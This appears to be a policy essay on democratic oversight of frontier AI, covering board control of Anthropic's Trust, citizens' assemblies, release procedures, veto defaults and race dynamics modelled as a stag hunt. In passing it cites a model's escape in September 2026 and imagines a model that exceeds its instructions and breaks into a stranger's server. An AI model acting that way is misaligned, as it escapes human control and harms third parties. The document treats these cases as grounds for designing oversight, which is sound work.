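An empty seat can take away the Trust's majority. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority of the board, but one of them left on 22 May, according to the business ethicist Kingston. By loops's count, the seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie. The Trust had held a working majority for less than six weeks. A rule that gave a vacant seat's vote to the Trust's remaining directors would prevent this.

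The share offering also gave the seven founders a jointly held share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Public shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Before the offering, a supermajority of investors could have ended the Trust, according to Fortune (2026). The Trust can therefore check the directors, but it has less power over the founders.

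If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share lapses, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then have staggered three-year terms, with directors split into three groups.

The filing says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but thezvi thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance. A more democratic alternative would put ordinary people on a developer's board. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly* suggests that a global citizens' assembly could join OpenAI's appointed board members or replace them.

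### What research finds about staggered terms

Argentina provided a natural experiment on term length. When it returned to democracy in 1983, it elected its whole lower house at once and then drew lots to decide which members would serve two years and which four, so that half the seats would come up for election every two years. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi, in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), found that the members with four-year terms did more legislative work. They think this is because effort takes time to pay off. Members of an AI assembly who served only six months might likewise decide that a hard subject was not worth learning.

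With staggered elections, some members are also always about to face voters. Kenneth Shepsle and colleagues found in 2009 that US senators bring more federal money to their states towards the end of their terms, though the House of Representatives partly offsets the effect. People chosen by lottery for a single term should be less likely to favour their constituents in this way because they have no election to win, but some may be thinking about their next job.

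The evidence on staggered boards in companies is mixed. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards tended to be worth less, perhaps because such boards protect bad managers from takeover. Martijn Cremers and colleagues followed companies over time and found in 2017 that those adopting staggered boards tended to gain value. Share prices are a poor measure of whether a board protects the public. Neither study tests the most important claim for frontier AI, that a staggered body ignores brief swings of opinion but follows lasting ones.

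### Dividing the work by task

Staggered terms cannot make one body good at everything. A citizens' assembly is well suited to questions of value, such as how much risk of a serious accident a society should accept in return for earlier cures. These questions rarely need an answer within a week and cannot be settled by technical training.

Diagnosing an incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's model in September 2026, needs experts who can start at once and see secret evidence.

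Responding to an emergency also involves values, because somebody has to lose access to a model or bear a risk. But an emergency leaves no time for discussion, so an assembly would have to decide beforehand what officials may do. For example, it could let them suspend a model for up to 14 days, require them to publish their reasons within 48 hours and forbid them to single out users by nationality. Under these limits, the US government could still have sent its June order to Anthropic in 90 minutes, but it could not have barred only foreigners.

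Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether the officials had kept to the limits. It should consider what they knew at the time, since a reckless release may turn out well and a sensible delay may prove unnecessary. If some of the evidence is secret, an inspector would have to check it and publish a summary. The reviewers should not be the people who set the limits, because those people might be reluctant to admit that the limits were bad.

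Values and technical judgement are hardest to keep apart when testers apply the assembly's limit. An assembly might accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident. Testers can't measure this chance directly, but they can measure how often a model exceeds its instructions. Someone has to decide which test result corresponds to a chance of one in a thousand, and that person could loosen or tighten the limit without a vote. Testers should therefore explain the conversion to the assembly and publish it before they test any particular model.

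Frazier's council of 100 citizens would divide the work in a similar way. It would choose the three model constitutions, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would test how models trained on each behave. A public petition would need 100,000 electronic signatures to put forward a candidate. Frazier expects few developers to give up federal contracts by ignoring all three, partly because large firms and charities might come to want the same standard.

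The constitutions would last for two years. The next council could keep, amend or replace them, and CAISI could recall the council early if models outgrew a constitution. This is a sensible mixture of stability and speed, but it gives CAISI a lot of influence, because CAISI would also vet the council's training material and analyse the candidates. Letting any 20 council members call a meeting would help limit that influence.

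Frazier seems to intend all 100 members to start and finish together. If 50 were replaced each year, the council's choices would reflect two years of opinion, but someone would have to run the three-month training every year. If the council chose all three constitutions by simple majority, 51 members could leave the other 49 with none they liked. Under the single transferable vote, a proportional method, any 26 members who agreed on a constitution could guarantee its selection.

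### Dividing the work by speed

In August 2026, Landemore proposed layers that would replace one another as time allows. The first is a global consultation through AI models, which could produce a draft statement of what most people want AI to do and never do within months. It could report results by region, so that a Western emphasis on individual privacy, for example, would not hide an African and Indian emphasis on development and control of data.

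In the second layer, people from around the world would test the first draft in an online discussion facilitated by AI systems, and would sometimes replace parts of it. The third layer would take years. Countries would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and pass the results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly.

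The fastest method would come first because nobody knows how much time there is. If AI develops very quickly, the world will at least have a draft, and if it develops slowly, better methods will take over. But the least representative layer would have the final word when decisions were most urgent. The first draft may also influence later ones more than it should, because people usually find it easier to amend a text than to start again. Later assemblies could reduce this problem by hearing evidence and agreeing on their own priorities before reading the draft.

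Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. Such a text could set out broad principles, but national bodies would still need to turn them into limits and tests, because regulators could not use the principles alone to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

### One release decision, step by step

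Suppose a country combines these ideas. Its citizens' assembly has 120 members who each serve for 18 months, and it replaces 40 of them every six months. A developer finishes a model that, like GPT-6.1 Astra, sometimes goes beyond its instructions.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | The assembly | Sets a limit: no general release if the model exceeds its instructions in more than 1 in 100 test tasks |
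| Day 0 | The developer | Hands over the model and its own test results |
| Days 1 to 21 | Independent testers | Find that the model exceeds its instructions in 3 in 100 tasks |
| Days 22 to 28 | The regulator | Allows release to vetted customers and delays general release by 60 days |
| Day 88 | The testers and the regulator | Test the improved model, which passes, and allow general release |
| About six months later | A new panel chosen by lottery | Reviews the limit, the tests and the delay |

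The assembly never meets about this model, and the vetted customers wait only four weeks. General release takes about 13 weeks, about twice the minimum delay Anthropic announced for its next training run. The regulator could shorten that wait by letting testers start before the developer has finished the model.

Developers supply evidence and can reply to the testers' findings before publication. They have no vote on the limit, except that an engineer has the same chance as anyone else of a seat in the assembly. Users also take part in the assembly, and the regulator has to hear how a delay would harm them. A hospital that was counting on the model could ask for early access as a vetted customer.

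Members of the affected public, including people who never use AI, make up most of the assembly. After the release, anyone harmed by the model can report an incident, and enough reports would oblige the testers to re-examine it. People abroad have no such role in a national system. The country could reserve some seats for them, or promise that its limits will be at least as strict as any standard a global assembly adopts.

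A guardian speaks for future generations. The guardian can delay only irreversible steps, and only once, for 30 days, so that one official doesn't have a say over every product. The guardian has no power over the release in the table because the model stays on the developer's computers. If the developer announced on day 100 that it would publish the weights, the guardian could make it wait and explain what would happen if someone obtained the model to do harm.

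Suppose the model breaks into a stranger's server on day 40, before general release, while only vetted customers have it. The regulator could suspend access at once without asking the assembly, but would have to restore it after 14 days unless the testers confirmed the danger.

### When vetoes multiply

Only the regulator can refuse a release in this example. If the assembly, the testers and the regulator each had to approve it, many more releases would be blocked. Suppose each body independently approves 70 per cent of proposals. All three would approve 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If only two approvals were required, about 78 per cent would pass.

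Real bodies would not decide independently, because they would look at much of the same evidence. If they always agreed, 70 per cent of proposals would pass under either rule. The figure for three vetoes would probably lie between 34 and 70 per cent, so the problem is real but smaller than if the bodies decided independently.

Whether extra vetoes make decisions more cautious depends on what happens when the bodies disagree. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that the more actors have to agree, and the further apart their views are, the harder it is to change the status quo. If a developer needs approval from all three bodies to release a model, their vetoes favour caution. If the developer may release it unless all three agree to a delay, the vetoes favour the developer, and only 34 per cent of proposed delays would go ahead. At present, in most cases,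 a developer that wants to release a model can do so.

Staggered terms make this worse when several bodies have to agree. If one body renews a third of its members every six months and another does so every two years, a new public majority may control the first within a year but have to wait nearly four years to control the second. A country that uses several layers should therefore let most of them advise, test or delay for a fixed time, and give very few a veto.

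Each deadline also needs a default outcome in case a body doesn't act in time. Otherwise a body could turn a power to delay into a veto by never finishing its work.

| What goes wrong | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hands over its evidence late | The testers' 21 days start later | The developer should not gain by leaving them less time |
| The testers need longer than 21 days | They get 21 more, then the regulator decides on the evidence so far | Testers should not have an unlimited veto |
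| The regulator misses its deadline | The test result decides: release after a pass, a 60-day delay after a failure | The assembly has already set the limit |
| Nobody renews an emergency suspension | Access returns after 14 days | Officials should have to justify a longer one |
| The assembly has not replaced an expired limit | The old limit applies for six more months | A safety rule should not disappear during an argument |

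Some of these defaults favour release and others favour caution, and a country could reasonably choose different ones. But it should choose them before any developer has a model waiting for a decision, because after that everyone will know which side each default helps.

### Who is responsible

With several bodies involved, each can blame another. Suppose the model passes its tests, goes on general release and then helps criminals steal from thousands of people. The assembly could say it relied on the testers, the testers could say they only applied the assembly's limit, and the regulator could say it followed the rules. Voters would not know whom to punish, and they could not vote out the assembly or the testers anyway.

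Giving each body a separate task makes it easier to assign blame. Reviewers can ask whether the limit was too loose, whether the tests missed something and whether the regulator ignored a warning, and a different body has to answer each question. One named official should also sign every release decision and give reasons for it. Testers should publish their own findings, so that the official cannot overstate how favourable they were.

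This would work less well once members have left. In a council with 18-month terms, everyone who set a limit may have gone by the time a harm appears. The law could require former members to give evidence to a review, but it would be unfair to punish people chosen by lottery for an honest mistake. Elected officials should therefore answer for the system as a whole, including whether they gave the assembly enough time and good enough advice.

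### How early choices become entrenched

The first assembly would set its limits when people knew least about frontier AI, and its successors might keep them out of habit. Developers would resist changes because they would have built their tests and products around the existing rules. If every change also needed the agreement of several bodies, a poor first choice could last for many years.

The designers of Anthropic's Trust tried to deal with this by making its rules easier to change at first. Stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. That makes sense for an experiment, but any mistake that goes unnoticed until the required majority is high becomes hard to fix. The investors whom the Trust was meant to restrain were also the ones who could change it.

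Expiry dates are a better remedy for the limits themselves. A limit could lapse after two years unless the assembly adopted it again. Members should vote on it alongside the alternatives, because an existing rule has an advantage when people are asked only whether to change it. The same approach would suit Frazier's constitutions, which later councils might otherwise keep just because companies had already trained models on them.

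An expiry clause limits someone's power only if it takes effect soon enough. The Anthropic founders' special share lapses when enough of them have left, not on a fixed date, and thezvi expects this to happen well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. A fixed date would be a stronger protection, though investors might like it less.

A country could stagger when the limits expire as well as when assembly members' terms end. If every limit expired on the same day, one unusual assembly could rewrite them all, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby its members. If limits lasted two years and a third of them expired every eight months, each assembly would have fewer questions to study, and nobody could change the whole system at once.

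## Whether developers and states would follow the result

A country could set up its assembly, testers and regulator carefully while a rival country carried on as before. The first country's developers would then have a good argument for ignoring the limits or asking parliament to lift them. A collective decision is only advice unless people lose something by ignoring it or expect everyone else to follow it.

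### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang argue that developers and governments mainly lack that expectation. They describe two linked races, one among American companies and the other between the United States and China. The international race is the companies' best excuse, since "if we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding regulation.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who stops trusting the others will settle for the hare. Here the stag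 is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 4 if both slow down. A developer that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If the chance that the other will slow down is p, slowing down has an average payoff of 4p, which is better than racing only if p is more than three quarters. A developer that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to slow down will therefore race, even if both would rather slow down together.

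Larger groups need even more trust. With five developers, each needs the other four to hold back. If those four decide independently, each must be more than 93 per cent likely to hold back for the chance that all four do so to exceed about 75 per cent (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75).

Penalties make trust less important. If a penalty cut the payoff from racing from 3 to 2, the two developers would need only a 50 per cent chance that the other would pace. Landemore suggests that countries that refuse to join a global process could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. But The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a threat to withhold chips would put little pressure on it.

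### When the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma

The argument depends on what a developer gets by racing while its rival holds back.

| One developer's choice | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance about the rival doesn't help, because even a developer certain that its rival will pace gets 5 from racing and only 4 from pacing. A penalty of 2 for racing would turn the game back into a stag hunt, where pacing is worthwhile if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pace, but someone would need the power to impose the penalty.

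Which game people are in depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose pacing together is worth 4, while racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it causes a catastrophe. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, so it is still better than pacing together. With a 30 per cent chance it is worth 3.5, and pacing together is better. The two are equal at 20 per cent. The Korea Times cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years, though that covers AI in general and not the extra danger from racing.

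Two sides can therefore disagree about which game they are playing. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated. A government that believes the warnings are exaggerated has good reason to race even if it trusts China completely, and China then has good reason to race too. An honest witness would only confirm each side's fears. The White House adviser David Sacks told the companies that they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry criticised fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. In these exchanges, neither government offered to slow down if the other did.

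The companies look more like players in a stag hunt, who will cooperate if they expect the others to. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both backed Amodei's call within hours. But Amodei would not let American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, and within that limit they lose little even if China races. Anthropic's six-week delay also suggests that a company that pauses briefly on its own loses far less than it would in the game. Neither the endorsements nor the delay is good evidence of what the companies would do if they might lose their lead by pausing.

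### What an assembly would add to verification

Landemore and Tang think assurance needs both verification and a witness whom all parties believe. Independent evaluators inside the companies could do the verification. The witness would be the global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose, which would be independent of the companies.

Such an assembly couldn't find a hidden data centre itself, so its assurances would be only as reliable as its inspectors. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be pacing. Inspectors clear 95 per cent of developers who are pacing, but also 40 per cent of those who are secretly racing. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is pacing rises to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.16), or about 78 per cent, which is just enough for the developer to pace too in the two-developer stag hunt. If the inspectors cleared half of the secret racers, the figure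 would be about 74 per cent and the developer would race, even if a more trusted body delivered the report.

An assembly could help more with deciding what counts as keeping a promise. The writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for extra caution but share no common benchmark. Somebody therefore has to choose a standard and later judge borderline cases. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes this kind of judgement as a natural task for an assembly, which can review whether an institution acted within accepted norms.

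The standard might not cover all of AI. In a Japanese television interview, recorded in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants translation and other safe uses to speed up, and would move computing power to them from less understood systems. Developers would lose less by pacing under such a rule, but inspectors would have a harder job because the same chips can train either kind of system.

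It is also far from certain that the Chinese and US governments would both believe an assembly. If 100 seats were allocated by population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States, although the two countries hold about 90 per cent of AI computing capacity. The US government could object to this allocation and doubt that members living in China were free to criticise their government. Both governments might find it easier to believe a joint inspectorate with staff from each country, whose findings the assembly could then judge in public.

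### Where binding authority could come from

| Source of authority | What refusal could cost | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Fines, court orders or a blocked release | Move abroad, or persuade legislators to change the law |
| Public contracts | Government business | Do without the contracts |
| Company charter | Directors' jobs, or a lawsuit | Change the charter, if the owners have the votes |
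| Treaty | Sanctions or complaints from other states | Withdraw, or never join |
| Reputation | Criticism, and perhaps exclusion from joint projects | Put up with it |

Statute is the strongest of these within one country. None of the three main bills in Congress gives a citizens' panel a role, but a legislature could require its regulator to adopt an assembly's limit within 60 days or publish reasons for refusing. Frazier's council would rely on conditions in public contracts. These need no criminal penalties, but a later government could drop them as easily as an earlier one imposed them.

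People who profit from a release are badly placed to judge whether it is safe, and a company's charter can address this conflict of interest. Democracy Without Borders made this argument, among others, for putting a citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board. But a charter binds only one company. If its rivals had no such rule, the company could end up slowing down alone, the worst outcome for a player in the stag hunt.

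Only a treaty would legally bind both the United States and China. Their one small agreement, in November 2024, was not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. It shows that rivals can agree on a shared danger, but a treaty to slow down AI would also require giving up a lead and admitting inspectors, which this agreement did not.

Reputational pressure is the quickest means of enforcement to use, but also the easiest to ignore. Landemore compares a global text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She expects governments to invoke the text and charities to cite it against violators, but concedes that many signatories of the declaration violate it daily.

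These sources could come one after another. The Korea Times recommends moving from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules and an international enforcement body. The ChinaTalk participants doubted that anything would last without legislation. Pledges may still be useful in the meantime, because inspectors can check whether they are kept and legislators can copy them into law.

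### France's climate convention and the Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible*, which argues that companies could gain by giving up some decisions, also sets out the Democracy Levels, a framework that grades how much of a decision an authority has handed over. At the bottom, the authority decides alone. Higher up, it consults a democratic process and then accepts the result as binding. At the top, the democratic system also decides which questions to take up and how to run itself.

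Meta's forums and OpenAI's survey belong near the bottom of this scale because each company chose the questions and could reject the answers. Ostbelgien's council is harder to place because it chooses its own subjects, which is a mark of the highest levels, but parliament can reject what its assemblies recommend. A single grade can hide this difference, so it helps to ask separately who sets the agenda and who can reject the result.

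France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how much less influence a public process can have than people were promised. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. President Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on large dividends.

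Many of the other proposals were weakened. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, for example, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. Members also wanted a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

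Parliament was entitled to amend the proposals, and the convention did change French law. The president's mistake was to promise something he could not deliver alone. A government that convenes an assembly on frontier AI should say beforehand who must respond to each kind of recommendation, by what date, and who may refuse. Promising only a parliamentary vote within three months would probably be better than promising more and depending on other people to deliver it.

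### Whether people accept a decision they lose

Even a binding decision works better if the losers comply willingly, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other people increases this consent. They recruited 181 Americans online, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives, and asked them to vote on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour.

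The researchers divided the participants into four groups. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. About half, including some of those interviewed, could explore a chart that placed other participants by their likely support for each proposal. Clicking on a person played recordings of that person describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them, whatever they had voted for.

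| Effect of the chart on people who had no interview | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was made | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 |
| Feeling that their own input mattered | 0.29 |

The chart made people more accepting without measurably changing what they thought of the proposals. But its effect on compliance, which matters most for frontier AI, was about half its effect on trust and statistically less certain. It also raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suspect that these people felt more invested and so took losing harder. Developers and governments have invested far more than an hour in an interview, so the chart may have even less effect on them.

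The comparison group saw only a vote and a result, so almost any explanation might have helped. Participants also didn't have to obey a real decision. The researchers had chosen which participants appeared on the chart so that the average matched the losing result. People's trust in the outcome rose even though it had been settled in advance, so an unfair process can still look fair.

In interviews afterwards, several participants said that a bare majority was not a good enough reason. They wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and to have a way to challenge or revise it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from law and sociology, without a new experiment. It distinguishes thin legality from thick legality. Thin legality means public, stable rules that officials apply consistently. In thick legality, people also recognise the rules as the work of their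 own political community.

Thin legality alone can make the use of power seem more legitimate. Abiri cites research in China in which it had this effect even for online censorship, though fair treatment had a larger effect. A developer could gain acceptance in the same way by publishing neat rules and setting up an appeals board. Abiri thinks such bodies can justify how a company uses its power, but not why it should have that power.

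Abiri proposes that institutions people already recognise should adopt the rules, explain them in familiar terms and guarantee an impartial second look at disputed decisions. This is a reason not to ask a new global assembly to issue rules directly, since few people would recognise it as speaking for them. Abiri expects a single global settlement to win little recognition, and suggests national or municipal rules with local additions. For example, an assembly's text would probably have more force in Brazil if Brazil's congress had debated and adopted it.

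### Openings at the United Nations and the G20

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with a scientific panel. Governments and other participants met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027. The dialogue is for discussing cooperation and cannot make rules for companies or states.

The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of such talks. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The non-profit Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign published practical steps for the next UN dialogue on 31 July and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This work is still preparatory, and no government has agreed to be bound by the assemblies' decisions.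 A permanent global assembly may be created separately. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were already setting one up, though it would deal with climate first.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to seek an agreement among governments called the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would provide much of the verification needed in a stag hunt. The Citizens' Track could help supply the witness if the compact's members agreed to let an assembly see the results of the checks and to answer its findings in public.
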